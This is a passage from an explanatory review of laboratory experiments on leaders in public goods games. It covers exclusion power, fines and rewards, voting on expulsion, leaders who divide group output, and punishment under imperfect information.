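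Whether the leader could exclude or reward also did not significantly affect followers' votes once past contributions were taken into account. If followers resented the threat of exclusion itself, we might expect them to vote against excluding leaders more often than against rewarding leaders with the same record. There is no sign that they did, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

Support for an excluding leader rose by about 13 percentage points between the two votes. Of the six groups that refused one before round 17, three brought the leader back before round 21, while two of the eight groups that had accepted one then refused. Rivas and Sutter think that a few rounds without a leader may have persuaded some people of the benefits of having one.

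They also describe a "success breeds success" pattern, in which leaders raise contributions and high contributions make groups want to keep their leader. The first claim is well supported for leaders who can exclude, because the researchers decided which groups had one. The second is harder to establish, because something else could explain both a group's low contributions and its vote against the leader. The leader might have set a poor example or used the power badly, or a committed free rider might have kept contributions low and then voted to remove the threat of exclusion. Either way, groups with low contributions, which most needed a leader with power, were the least likely to agree on one.

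For the same reason, the last eight rounds provide little evidence about the effect of exclusion power when a group has chosen it. Average contributions in the exclusion treatment fell from 20.8 to 16.8, while in the groups that had never had a leader they fell from 10.0 to 5.0. But the 16.8 average includes both groups that kept their leader and groups that did not, and these already differed before the vote. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein give another reason to be careful about groups that lose the power, which is that members learn little from cooperation under threat about who would cooperate without the threat.

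### Unequal endowments

These results may not generalise, and the clearest evidence is an experiment by three of the same researchers. In *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity*, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007) gave group members different endowments. A leader still raised average contributions, but by less than in groups with equal endowments. When members did not know how the endowments were distributed, the leader had almost no effect. Giving the leader the power to exclude did not significantly raise contributions.

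One likely reason is that it becomes unclear what counts as free riding. When everyone has 25 points, a follower who gives 5 after the leader has given 20 is obviously holding back. If one member has 40 points and another has 10, it is reasonable to expect either equal amounts or equal shares of the endowment, and people tend to prefer the standard that suits them. If members don't know each other's endowments, a contribution of 5 points could be half of a 10-point endowment or an eighth of a 40-point one. It is then hard for the leader to tell whom to exclude and for followers to tell how much they must give to avoid exclusion.

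The incentives change too. Suppose that three members give 10 points each and the leader expects a richer fourth member to give 30, with the same return of 0.4 as before. The rich member would get back 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, so they would be 6 points better off if excluded. Each of the others gives 10 and gets back 24, so they would lose 14 points if excluded, but they also have the least to give. In general, a member loses from exclusion only if their own contribution is less than two-thirds of what the others give together. When all four members give the same amount, each contribution is one-third of what the others give together, so any member would lose from exclusion.

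Exclusion power had a very large effect when endowments were equal, and a similar effect in Levati and colleagues' unequal groups would probably have reached significance. Inequality therefore probably weakens the power greatly, though exclusion may still have had an effect in these groups that was too small or too variable to be significant.

### How far the results apply

No one seems to have directly replicated the exclusion treatment. Rivas and Sutter's figures come from the same 14 groups, so they are not a second result. Levati and colleagues ran the closest thing to a new test and found that exclusion power made no significant difference under their conditions. Croson and colleagues tested a fixed rule that excluded the lowest contributor, so no leader had to decide whether to exclude anyone. The effect in Jena is too large to dismiss as chance, but its size should be treated as a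 single estimate from one laboratory.

The design probably made exclusion look weaker than it could be. Exclusion lasted only one round, the leader could remove only one person at a time, and everyone knew the excluded member would be back.

Other features of the design helped the leader. The leader saw exactly how much each member contributed. The experimenters carried out each exclusion, so it always took effect and the excluded member got nothing from the pot. Players were anonymous and could not fine the leader or organise against them, so they could retaliate only by contributing less or, after round 16, by voting no.

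Excluded members also had no other group to join. They earned 25 points, the same as in a group where nobody contributes and 12 fewer than the 37 points they would have earned by staying in a group where everyone gives 20. If they could have joined a group without a leader, where members earned about 31 points on average, they would have lost only about 6 points by being excluded. A selfish follower would then have had good reason to free ride even if removal was certain.

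The experiment also had no treatment in which a member could exclude others without contributing first. The comparison therefore shows what exclusion power adds to leading by example, but not whether the example itself made a difference. In their own experiment, Gürerk and colleagues found that leading by example added nothing to the power to fine or reward. If exclusion works the same way, a member who could exclude others but contributed at the same time as them might have raised contributions just as much.

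## Separating the effect of the leader from the effect of the penalty

In Jena, only groups with a leader could exclude anyone, but groups might have done just as well if their members had held that power jointly, or if a fixed rule had removed free riders. Economists have studied more thoroughly whether fines need a leader than whether exclusion does.

### Fines and rewards with and without a leader

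Gürerk and colleagues gave the same powers to groups with and without a leader. The 288 students in Aachen formed 72 groups of four and played for 20 rounds, with an endowment of 20 points and a return of 0.4. In half the groups, a randomly chosen leader contributed first in every round, while in the other half everyone contributed at the same time. Within each half, a third of the groups could reward, a third could fine and a third could do neither.

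Where there was a leader, only the leader could fine or reward, using the 20 extra points. In leaderless groups each member received 5 extra points for this purpose, so the group as a whole had the same budget. Each point spent changed the other player's earnings by 3 points in both cases. Average contributions were as follows:

| Power | With a leader | Without a leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
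| None | 9.8 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
| Rewards | 14.5 | 15.9 | −1.4 |
| Fines | 13.8 | 16.9 | −3.1 |

Leaderless groups contributed more in all three comparisons, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Rewards and fines made a bigger difference than having a leader. In leaderless groups, rewards raised contributions by 4.6 points and fines by 5.6, and both effects are significant. In groups with a leader, rewards raised contributions by 4.7 points and fines by 4.0. Gürerk and colleagues conclude that the rewards and fines raised contributions and that the leader added nothing.

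With only 12 groups of each type, the estimates are imprecise. The standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 5 points on the 3.1-point difference under fines, so the effect of having a leader could range from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of nearly 2. A large benefit from the leader is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The leader contributes first and holds all the power, whereas the members of a leaderless group contribute simultaneously and share it. The leader's good example might have helped while the concentration of power did harm, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Separating them would have required groups in which one member held the power but contributed at the same time as everyone else.

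The leader's example seems to have mattered less once the leader could fine or reward followers. The average correlation between the leader's contributions and the followers' was 0.75 when the leader had neither power, 0.50 with fines and 0.21 with rewards.

Contributions fell from the first half of the game to the second in all groups with no powers or with rewards. They stayed at 13.8 points under a leader who could fine, and rose from 16.3 to 17.5 in leaderless groups with fines.

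### Why one punisher might do worse than three

Each member of a leaderless group had five points to spend on fines, and four were enough to cancel the gain from keeping 20 points, so one willing punisher could cancel a free rider's gain. A free rider in such a group faced three potential punishers, compared with only one for a follower under a leader.

Suppose half of all people are willing to pay to fine someone. Half of the leaders would then never impose a fine, but in a leaderless group, all three of a free rider's peers would be unwilling only one time in eight. If this is right, average contributions should vary more across groups with a leader, because fining depends on one person. Average contributions did vary more across groups whose leader could fine (a standard deviation of 6.8 points) than across leaderless groups with fines (4.4), but with 12 groups of each kind, a difference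 of this size could be chance.

In one regression by Gürerk and colleagues, which allows for what others gave in the previous round, the power to fine raises contributions by an estimated 2.1 points in groups without a leader. In groups with a leader, the estimate depends on how much the leader contributes. It is 3.7 points when the leader contributes nothing and falls by 0.16 for each point the leader gives. At the average leader's contribution of 14.6, it is about 1.3 points, less than in groups without a leader. So fines seem to matter most when the leader contributes little.

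### What leaders did better

Leaders fined their followers less often than members of leaderless groups fined each other. The number of observations in the regressions implies that followers received a fine from their leader on 90 occasions in the first 19 rounds, or 13% of the time. Members of leaderless groups received one on 204 occasions, or 22% of the time.

Leaders' fines also seemed to change behaviour more than peers' fines did. For each point a leader spent on a fine, the follower gave 1.17 points more in the next round, compared with 0.35 points for each point a peer spent. If the increase lasted, a leader who got back 0.4 points for every point contributed would recover the cost in a little over two rounds, and a peer in about seven. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that followers may find a fine more acceptable from someone who took the risk of contributing first.

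These estimates probably exaggerate the difference. The heaviest fines go to people who have just given very little, and those people have the most room to give more next time, fined or not. The regression does not control for this. The problem is likely to be worse for leaders, because they matched their fines more closely to how far a follower's contribution fell below those of the other followers.

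Leaders were also less likely than peers to fine someone who had given more than they had. Such fines made up 3.3% of leaders' fines and 13.3% of peers' fines. One motive for fining a high contributor is revenge for an earlier fine, which leaders did not have because followers could not fine them. Leaders also gave more than followers on average, so they had fewer chances to fine someone who had given more, which probably explains some of the gap as well.

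None of this made the groups with leaders richer. The table shows average earnings per round without the extra points that the experimenters handed out for fines:

| Power | With a leader | Without a leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 26.8 |
| Fines | 26.6 | 27.6 |

Fines raised contributions by 40–50% but earnings by less than one point, because the cost of the fines to both sides used up most of the gain. Leaders wasted less on fines than peers did, but their groups also produced less to begin with. Groups with rewards earned much more (33.8 with a leader and 35.4 without), largely because the experiment was designed so that every point spent on a reward created two new ones.

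### Leaders who choose between rewards and fines

A more recent experiment looks more favourable to leaders. In *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang, Elvis and colleagues, 2024), 160 Chinese students played in groups of four for 32 rounds, with the same endowment, return and 1-to-3 ratio as in Aachen. The computer drew a new leader each round, and leaders who fined or rewarded others paid for it from their own earnings.

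| Type of group (10 of each) | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Leader without power | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| Leader who can reward | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| Leader who can fine | 14.4 | 26.8 |

The last two earnings figures are averages weighted by three followers to each leader. Zhang and colleagues report lower averages, 26.9 and 26.3, which give the two roles equal weight.

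Having a leader raised contributions by 2.9 points, and the power to fine raised them by another 6.8. The power to fine therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gain, almost exactly the share that exclusion power had in Jena. But this experiment has the same limitation as the one in Jena, because it included no leaderless groups that could fine or reward. The results from Aachen suggest that such groups might well have contributed as much as the ones with leaders.

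Two features of the design may have helped these leaders. Someone who never fined anyone led for only one round at a time, so a group was not stuck with a lenient leader. A leader who fined someone had a three-in-four chance of being a follower in the next round and benefiting from any increase in contributions without having to go first. Baseline contributions were also very low, and leading by example tends to add more where leaderless groups give little.

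Fines also protected the leaders. Leaders without power earned 20.3 points, less than members of leaderless groups, while leaders who could fine earned 25.5 even after paying for the fines.

The leaders still seemed to prefer rewards. In an average group, they gave 66 rewards and imposed 27 fines over the whole game, out of 96 opportunities for each. Contributions under the two powers did not differ significantly.

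In these experiments each leader had only one of the two powers. In *Motivating Teammates* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2009), leaders chose between rewards and fines, and each choice applied for ten rounds. At first, 19 of the 20 leaders chose rewards. Many switched to fines after seeing contributions fall, and by the third and last phase most were using fines. Leaders with more free riders in their group were more likely to switch. Contributions rose immediately after a switch to fines and stayed higher.

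The groups that ended up with fines already differed from those that kept rewards, so comparing the two would be misleading. The change within a group is more informative, because the leader was the same person before and after the switch to fines. Members also contributed simultaneously, so the leader could not set an example within a round. Contributions might have recovered somewhat at the start of a new phase even without fines, but a lasting increase is more likely to come from the fines.

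### A single designated punisher

Several other experiments tested the kind of group missing in Aachen, in which one member can fine the others but does not contribute first. *Constraining free-riding in public goods games* (O'Gorman, Henrich and van Vugt, 2009) compared a single punisher with peer punishment. A single punisher was enough to sustain cooperation, but contributions were no higher than when everyone could fine. Gürerk and colleagues report that *Promoting Cooperation* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found much the same when players could use both rewards and fines.

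*Enforcing cooperation in public goods games* (Grieco, Faillo and Zarri, 2017) tested several ways of choosing the punisher. Contributions under a randomly chosen punisher did not differ from those under peer punishment, but they were significantly higher when the power to punish went to whoever had contributed most in the current round.

There are two likely reasons. A free rider can never hold the power under this rule, and whoever holds it has shown some willingness to pay for the group's benefit. The power is also a prize for giving the most, and competition over rank can raise contributions even when nobody is fined. The experiment does not measure how much each of these matters.

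Other results suggest that who punishes matters more than how many people do. *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership* (Harrell and Simpson, 2016) found that groups gave more under leaders who cared about others' outcomes than under more selfish leaders. But even the groups with less selfish leaders gave no more than groups with peer punishment.

Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) found that when players see each other's contributions imperfectly, letting only one person punish eliminated perverse punishment, in which fines fall on those who have contributed, but did not increase cooperation. This fits the Aachen finding that leaders' fines are better targeted but don't make the group more cooperative overall.

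In small experiments, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Still, contributions in these comparisons were never higher with a randomly chosen punisher than in a group where everyone could fine. Giving one person the power to fine seems to be enough, but there is little evidence that it works better than giving it to everyone.

### Exclusion by vote

A leader might be more useful for exclusion than for fines, because one group member can fine another without asking anybody, whereas excluding someone normally requires the rest of the group to go along with it. The best way to check is to look at leaderless groups that exclude members.

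In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups of 16 Brown University students vote members out. Each member had 10 experimental dollars a round, and the return was 0.2. After every round but the last, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against someone, that person moved to a second group for the rest of the 15 rounds, with an endowment of only 5 dollars. Everyone who voted for the expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar.

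This is a much harsher penalty than the one in Jena. If all 16 members contribute everything, each earns 32 dollars a round. A free rider earns 40, a gain of 8. The second group was never large enough to make contributing profitable, and most of its members soon gave nothing, so an expelled member could expect about 5 dollars a round, 27 less than under full cooperation. A 30% chance of expulsion is therefore enough to deter free riding if the expelled member would miss just one round of full cooperation, and a 3% chance is enough if they would miss ten. In Jena, exclusion barely deterred a selfish follower even when it was certain.

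Without the expulsion vote, contributions started at 67% of the endowment, dropped to 31% by the third round and ended at 8%. When groups that had already played without the vote played with it, contributions started at 83% and rose to nearly 98% by round 12. Groups that played with the vote twice contributed even more the second time, with every remaining member giving the full endowment from round 10 to round 13.

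These groups expelled few people. Groups that had first played without the vote expelled an average of 4.5 of their 16 members. Groups that began with expulsion removed an average of 2.25 members the first time and 1.25 the second. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or the next-lowest, expelled at the same time as the lowest. Members could also see how many votes they had received, so votes served as a warning even when they failed to expel anyone. Each vote against a member was associated with an increase of about 40 experimental cents in that member's next contribution.

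Expulsion still cost the remaining members money. The expelled members had contributed a little over 6 dollars on average in their last round. Had they continued, each of the others would have received about 1.20 dollars a round from them, much more than the voting charge. Members who cared only about money, and knew that everyone else did too, would never have voted to expel anyone. The votes therefore suggest that many players were willing to pay to remove a free rider themselves, without a leader to do it for them.

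Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when there was no further vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think members who cooperate under threat never learn to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* extended their design to groups that could expel members only once, after round 5 of 15. Some of these groups also knew they would vote on punishment after round 10, and this prospect raised contributions until the vote.

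A leader may be able to prevent some of this decline. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* (2019), people with a cooperative leader cooperated more, while cooperative peers had less influence. Those who had cooperated more also cooperated more in a later decision that nobody could punish and that the rest of the group would not hear about. However, this was a single decision very similar to their earlier ones, so some of them may have acted out of habit.

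### Choosing the threat, or leaving it to a rule

Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2020), in *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, tested whether groups would choose to allow exclusion votes. Groups of five in Magdeburg, Germany, played four phases of five rounds, with an endowment of 10 tokens and a return of 0.4. Before each phase, they decided by majority whether to play the ordinary game or one in which they could vote members out. A member was excluded if more than half of the other members voted for it. Excluded members kept their endowment but received nothing from the pot until the phase ended.

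When the option to exclude was free, 30% of the groups chose the version with exclusion at first, and 96% did by the last phase. When the option cost every member a fifth of the endowment, the share rose from 4% to 52%. Supporters contributed more than opponents the first time their group played with exclusion (83% against 59% in the first round, when the option was free), but this difference mostly disappeared with experience.

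Members contributed 41% of their endowment on average in the ordinary game and 76% when they could exclude others at no charge. The groups excluded only their lowest contributors, and the second figure leaves those members out, so it would have been higher even if nobody had changed their behaviour. When Dannenberg and colleagues dropped the lowest contributors from the ordinary game as well, contributions were still significantly higher when groups could exclude members.

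Contributions fell steeply in the fifth round of each phase, which had no vote after it. If they fell to about 41%, the average in the ordinary game, they must have averaged roughly 85% in the first four rounds.

Groups that chose exclusion might have been more cooperative to begin with. Dannenberg and colleagues therefore had new groups play the same sequence of games as the original ones, but without a choice. These groups gave 73% when exclusion was free and 71% when it was costly, compared with 76% and 74% in the groups that chose it. The differences are not significant, which suggests that the threat works about as well when someone else imposes it. This helps interpret the Jena experiment, where the votes on keeping the leader made it impossible to tell whether an imposed threat works as well as a chosen one.

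Higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings. Members, including those who were excluded, earned an average of 15.7 tokens a round with free exclusion, 14.1 in the ordinary game, and only 12.4 with costly exclusion.

Croson and colleagues tested a rule that automatically excluded the lowest contributor, and it led to what Dannenberg and colleagues describe as very high levels of cooperation. An automatic rule removes any doubt about whether somebody will carry out the threat. The result also means that exclusion can raise contributions without a leader's judgement or example.

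### What the leader probably added in Jena

Splitting the Jena result into 3 points for the leader and 7.7 for exclusion power assumes that the leader is added first. In Aachen, where all the combinations exist, the split changes with the order. Adding the leader first gives −1.5 points for the leader and +4.0 for fines, while adding fines first gives +5.6 for fines and −3.1 for the leader. The 7.7 points in Jena are the effect of exclusion power in groups that already have a leader and should not be credited to leadership.

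A group without a leader would probably have achieved most of that gain. Exclusion power raised contributions by 31% of the endowment in Jena, where a leader held it, and by 35% in Magdeburg, where the members held it jointly. The experiments differ in many ways, so the close match is partly luck, but the leader seems unlikely to be essential if groups that vote do about as well.

There are still reasons to think the leader mattered somewhat. The Jena groups reached 83% with a weaker penalty. In Magdeburg, if everyone else gives the same amount, a free rider loses more from each round of exclusion than they gain from free riding, and exclusion usually lasted for several rounds. In Jena, the loss and the gain were equal. The leader's contribution may have made this weaker threat more effective by showing followers how much they had to give to avoid exclusion. Followers in Jena did match an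 excluding leader's contribution very closely.

The Jena leaders also kept their groups fuller, with about 3% of places empty at any time, compared with about 14% in Magdeburg. Much of this difference comes from how long exclusions lasted, but the voting groups also seem to have removed people about twice as often.

To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to keep the one-round exclusion from Jena and let a leader decide in some groups and a majority in others. It would also need groups in which the person who decides does not contribute first. Until then, the safest conclusion is that contributions rise when members expect someone to exclude free riders, and that having a leader is one way to create that expectation. A leader who can act alone may be especially useful where members cannot easily organise a vote, but the group then depends on how that person uses the power.

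## Misuse, mistakes and refusal of a leader's power

The leaders in Jena and Aachen had few ways to enrich themselves. They gained nothing directly from excluding a follower, and they had to pay to fine one. Power is often more profitable. A manager who sets bonuses, for example, may be able to keep whatever the staff do not get. Other experiments have given leaders this kind of power, and some also let followers refuse it or remove the leader.

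### Leaders who divide the proceeds

In *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams*, van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton (2008) had 80 students at Tilburg University play in groups of four for 15 rounds. In each round, every member chose to work or to shirk. Shirking paid 120 points. Working paid nothing directly but raised the group's output, which was 60 points times the square of the number of workers, so 60 points for one worker and 960 for four. In half of the groups, each member got a quarter of the output. In the other half, one member, chosen at random to lead, saw who had worked and then divided the output as he or she liked.

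In theory, nobody works under either arrangement. With equal shares, a member whose three partners all work earns 240 by working and 255 by shirking. A selfish leader would keep all the output, so the others would have no reason to work.

An average of 1.75 members worked when shares were equal and 3.03 when a leader set them. Group earnings rose from 584 to 798 points a round, out of a possible 960. Most leaders split the output equally among those who had worked and gave the shirkers nothing. They did this in 97 of the 118 rounds in which they worked themselves. Withholding a share is cheaper than a fine because it costs neither the leader nor the group anything.

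Most leaders did not keep this up. Six of the ten took the entire output for themselves at some point, four of them in round 14. Two others failed to divide the output evenly at the start, and their groups soon stopped working. Only two leaders kept rewarding work until the end. Once a leader had taken everything, members of those six groups worked in only 3 of their 40 remaining decisions.

The timing makes sense for a selfish leader, who can take everything only once. Suppose two rounds remain and everyone has worked in the first of them. A leader who takes the 960 points now will earn only 120 by shirking in the last round, for a total of 1,080. A leader who shares now gets 240 and can take 960 in the last round if the others work again, for a total of 1,200. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that they will work again is at least 13 in 15.

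It can therefore make sense for followers to trust a leader who is probably selfish. In a single round, a follower earns 120 by shirking, while working earns 240 if the leader shares and nothing if the leader does not. Working makes sense only if at least half of all leaders are fair. With two rounds, a quarter is enough, because selfish leaders have a reason to imitate fair ones in the first round. Each extra round halves the required share, so with 15 rounds even one fair leader in 30,000 would be enough for everyone to work at first. If one leader in five is fair, as van der Heijden and colleagues observed, the model predicts full cooperation up to round 13, with selfish leaders starting to take everything from then on. The data fit this quite well. They also imply that many rounds of fair treatment are weak evidence of what a leader will do near the end.

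### Who gets the gain

Two later experiments also found that contributions rise when a leader divides the proceeds, but followers benefited less. *Team Incentives and Leadership* (Drouvelis, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) used groups of four workers and a leader who could not work. Each worker had ten units of effort a round, and each unit was worth 30 points to the worker if kept or 60 points of output if contributed. *The Team Allocator Game* (Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues, 2021) used the public goods game with four players, an endowment of 20 points and a return of 0.4. The experiment required the leader to contribute all 20 points and, for a fair comparison, required the same of one member of each leaderless group.

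| Experiment | | Average contribution | A follower earns | The leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Heijden and colleagues | Equal shares | 44% | 146 | – |
| | Leader divides | 76% | 186 | 239 |
| Drouvelis and colleagues | Equal shares | 30% | 391 | 300 |
| | Leader divides | 76% | 430 | 687 |
| Karakostas and colleagues | Equal shares | 49% | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| | Leader divides | 75% | 26.5 | 39.3 |

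Contributions are shares of the maximum. In the last two experiments, they exclude the leader. The leader's earnings under equal shares in those experiments are those of the inactive fifth member and the forced contributor.

In the experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues, the leader got about 70% of the increase in the group's earnings, and the workers' gain was not statistically significant. When some workers were more productive than others, the leader got about 95% of the increase. Yet the leaders weren't especially greedy by one standard, because when workers were equally productive, they kept about a fifth of the output, an equal share for one of five people, although they had borne none of the cost of producing it.

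Followers in the experiment by Karakostas and colleagues contributed 50% more but ended up with fewer points. This is partly because a leader who divides the pot can take back what followers would gain from the leader's forced contribution under equal sharing. Equal sharing treats the leader badly, since each of the three followers gets 8 of the points produced by the leader's 20, however little they contribute themselves. Leaders took an average of 39 points from the pot, compared with 26 under an equal division and 32 under a division in proportion to contributions. Measured against the proportional division, they kept about 7 of the 72 points that the followers' contributions produced, which seems fairly restrained.

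Karakostas and colleagues also varied how contributions turned into output. When only the lowest contribution counted, having a leader made no difference. If one member gives nothing, there is nothing to divide, so the leader can't reward the others. When only the highest contribution counted, followers' contributions rose from 6.9 to 14.0 points with a leader, but most of the extra was wasted. Followers seem to have contributed mainly to show the leader that they deserved a share. Their earnings fell from 38 to 30 points, while the leader earned 57.

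Restricting whom a leader can penalise may prevent some abuse. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe an experiment by Vyrastekova and van Soest in which a "police officer" kept the fines paid by people who took too much from a shared resource, but could not fine anyone else. Overuse fell substantially. Without such a restriction, a penalty may be less effective when the punisher profits from it, because people may doubt the motive. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested this idea by paying some punishers a bonus for taking money from other players.

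### Voting on how much power to give

Drouvelis and colleagues then let 195 other students decide how much power a leader should have. Before each of three blocks of ten rounds, the workers voted on what share of the output, from none to all, the leader would divide. The rest was split equally among the workers. The computer picked one worker's vote at random and applied it.

The average vote ranged from 26% to 45%, and the most common vote in every block was for no power. Many groups in Jena had also voted to do without a leader who could exclude.

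Voting for limited power was reasonable. When workers were equally productive, they earned 378 points a round if the leader controlled none of the output, 450 if the leader controlled 40% and 475 if the leader controlled all of it, so a moderate amount of power brought most of the benefit. The votes for no power at all are harder to explain by self-interest, unless these workers expected worse leaders than they would have had or disliked the leader earning more than they did. In groups with unequal productivity, the less productive workers gained almost nothing from a powerful leader (390 points against 383), so they had little reason to vote for one.

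### Expelling the leader

Followers reacted more strongly when they could remove the leader. Van Leeuwen, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015), in *Authority and Centrality*, had 475 students in Amsterdam play in groups of five, with an endowment of 50 points and a return of 0.6. In some groups, after everyone had contributed, a randomly chosen leader decided how much of the common fund to keep, and the other four split the rest equally. After five rounds, players joined new groups but kept their roles.

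Some groups could also vote on expulsion after each of the first four rounds. Voting was free, and three votes were enough to remove a member from a group of five. An expelled member received only the endowment for the rest of the five rounds.

To compare leaders with followers, van Leeuwen and colleagues calculated a cooperation score. A follower's score is the share of the endowment they contribute. A leader's score is the share they contribute multiplied by the amount they return to the others, as a fraction of what the others would get from an equal division. For example, a leader who contributes everything and returns half of the others' equal share scores 50%.

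Without expulsion, leaders scored higher on cooperation (46%) than their followers (38%). But leaders looked worse to their followers than this score implies. A leader loses nothing by contributing, because every point becomes three points in a fund that the leader controls. Followers had good reason to be unhappy, since they earned 78 points a round, while leaders earned 183 and members of groups in which nobody had authority earned 102.

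When groups could expel members, they removed over 40% of the leaders after the first round and over 90% by the end of the fourth. They removed fewer than 20% of the followers. In the first two or three rounds, leaders scored about as high as followers, and even fully cooperative leaders got more votes against them than fully cooperative followers did.

A follower may vote this way to earn more points, even without resenting authority. Once the leader is gone, the remaining four play an ordinary public goods game with equal shares. Suppose half of all players always cooperate, while the rest are selfish and will take what they can in the last round. A selfish follower can then expect 95 points in the last round without the leader, but 87.5 with a leader who has behaved well so far, because that leader might keep the whole fund. In this model, a selfish follower gains by expelling a cooperative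 leader whenever fewer than two-thirds of players are reliable cooperators.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues think followers also disliked the authority itself, since leaders got the position by chance and set their own share first. Another version of the experiment offers some evidence for this. In that version, expelling the leader split the other four members into two separate pairs, which made expulsion so costly that the model predicts nobody would expel a cooperative leader. Groups still expelled about half of their leaders, although these leaders scored about as high as followers.

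These leaders also had less to offer than the ones in Tilburg. They could take from the fund, but they had to give all followers the same amount, so they could not reward a contributor or penalise a free rider. Drouvelis and colleagues cite an experiment by Abeler and colleagues in which workers made little effort when an employer had to pay two of them equally, and more when the employer could pay them different amounts. Followers might have kept a leader who could give them different amounts. The Amsterdam result is therefore strong evidence that people will remove a leader who can only take, but weaker evidence about leaders whose power makes others contribute.

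### What protects a central player

In other Amsterdam groups, nobody had authority, but one member connected two pairs of players who could play together only through that member. Expelling the connecting member left two separate groups of two.

Expelling a member reduces what the others can earn. If everyone in a group of five contributes the full 50 points, each earns 150. After the group expels an ordinary member, the remaining four can earn 120 each. After it expels the central player, the remaining four are left in pairs and can earn only 60 each.

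Central players took some advantage of their position, contributing 69% of their endowment compared with 77% for other members. Their groups were no more likely to expel them than to expel anyone else, and central players who gave little got fewer votes against them than other members who gave equally little. Van Leeuwen and colleagues call this tolerated theft, an anthropological term for letting someone take more than their share because stopping them isn't worth it. The theft was small, and these groups did no worse overall than groups without a central player.

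The same reasoning should apply when a leader can exclude followers. A follower the group cannot do without has little reason to fear exclusion.

### Followers who can stay out

In Jena and Aachen, followers could not expel or fine their leader, and they had no other group to join. But leaders can also attract followers who have an alternative. In *Of Coordinators and Dictators*, Fleiß and Palan (2012) let people choose each round between a group with voluntary contributions and a group in which a randomly selected member set everyone's contribution. In one version, this member had to contribute the same amount as the others, and in another, this member could contribute less. People joined these groups in both versions, and contributions there were very high.

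One possible reason for the difference from Amsterdam is that the choice came up again every round, so a bad leader could do only limited damage. Another is that the leader in this experiment forced everyone to contribute, which protected each member from free riders. Accepting a leader in Amsterdam brought followers no such protection.

### Who holds the power

The leader's character also matters. In *The Dynamics of Prosocial Leadership*, Harrell and Simpson gave some groups a leader who cared about others' outcomes and other groups a more selfish leader. Only the leader could impose fines. Leaders who cared about others contributed more after getting this power than before, while the more selfish leaders contributed less. Followers changed their contributions in the same direction, which widened the gap between the two kinds of group.

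Harrell and Simpson conclude that the unselfish leaders were even better than peer punishment at maintaining high contributions. This is an exception to the usual finding that a single punisher does no better than a group whose members can all fine each other. It suggests that a well-chosen punisher can do better, but the experimenters knew whom to choose because they had measured people's attitudes to others, while most groups would have to guess.

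*Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* describes a follow-up with randomly chosen leaders. Harrell had 55 groups of four play nine rounds without fines and nine with them. In 28 groups only the leader could fine, and in 27 everyone could. Average contributions were about the same in both types of group, but each group's result depended heavily on its leader. Each extra point the leader contributed was associated with 0.30 extra points from each follower in the next round, or 0.18 after controlling for the whole group's contributions. The fines followers had just received made no significant difference after controlling for the leader's contribution.

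Harrell estimates that followers gave more than members of comparable peer punishment groups only if their leader gave at least 14 of the 20 points. In a final decision, when nobody could fine any more, the threshold was about 16. Below that level, followers gave less than people who had been under peer punishment, so a leader's bad example can also outlast the leader's power. These thresholds are rough, since Harrell did not control how much each leader gave, and some leaders may have given more because their group was already cooperative.

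However, leaders do not always need to contribute themselves. In the experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues, leaders could not contribute at all but rewarded effort directly in every round, and their workers still made 76% of the maximum effort. A leader's example probably matters more when the leader's only power is an occasional fine.

### When the leader cannot see clearly

These leaders and those in Aachen all saw exactly what each follower had done, and the Aachen leaders rarely fined high contributors. A leader with poor information will sometimes penalise a contributor and sometimes miss a free rider, and both errors weaken the incentive to contribute.

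In the 25-point game, a follower who withholds 20 points gains 12. Suppose the leader fines everyone who appears to have given nothing, but gets it wrong 20% of the time. A free rider is then fined 80% of the time and a contributor 20% of the time. Contributing reduces the chance of a fine by only 60 percentage points, so the fine has to be 12 / 0.6 = 20 points to cancel the gain, compared with 12 points if the leader made no mistakes. For an error rate of *e*, the fine has to be 12 / (1 − 2*e*).

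The group also loses more points from each mistake when fines are larger. The last column shows how many points the group loses to mistaken fines in a round when all three followers contribute, assuming the leader pays one point for every three deducted. For comparison, the group gains 48 points a round when all four members give 20.

| Error rate | Fine needed | Cost of mistaken fines per round |
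|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0 |
| 10% | 15 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 |
| 30% | 30 | 36 |
| 40% | 60 | 96 |

At an error rate of 30%, mistaken fines use up three-quarters of the gain from cooperating, and at 40% they cost twice as much as the group gains. Exclusion of the kind used in Jena is even more vulnerable to error, because it only just deters a selfish follower when there are no mistakes, and any error makes free riding the better choice.

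Giving the power to one person solves only part of this problem. In the experiment by Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, doing so ended fines on contributors but did not raise cooperation. This is probably because it removes the motive for revenge but does not help the punisher recognise free riders.

A trial under way in Cologne will provide more evidence on leaders with poor information. In *Leadership Turnover and the Stability of Cooperation Standards in Teams*, Regener (2026) plans to study at least 80 groups, each with three workers and a leader, over 20 rounds. The leader sees the group's average effort but only a rough and unreliable signal of what each worker did, and can reward or penalise workers within limits. In half of the groups, a new leader with the same powers takes over after round 10. Regener will compare effort in the three rounds before and after this point, which can show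 whether cooperation depends on the particular person in charge. The trial cannot measure how much harm the poor information does, because all leaders get the same unreliable signals. It is due to end in September 2027.

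## Field evidence: Uganda, Ethiopia and Bolivia

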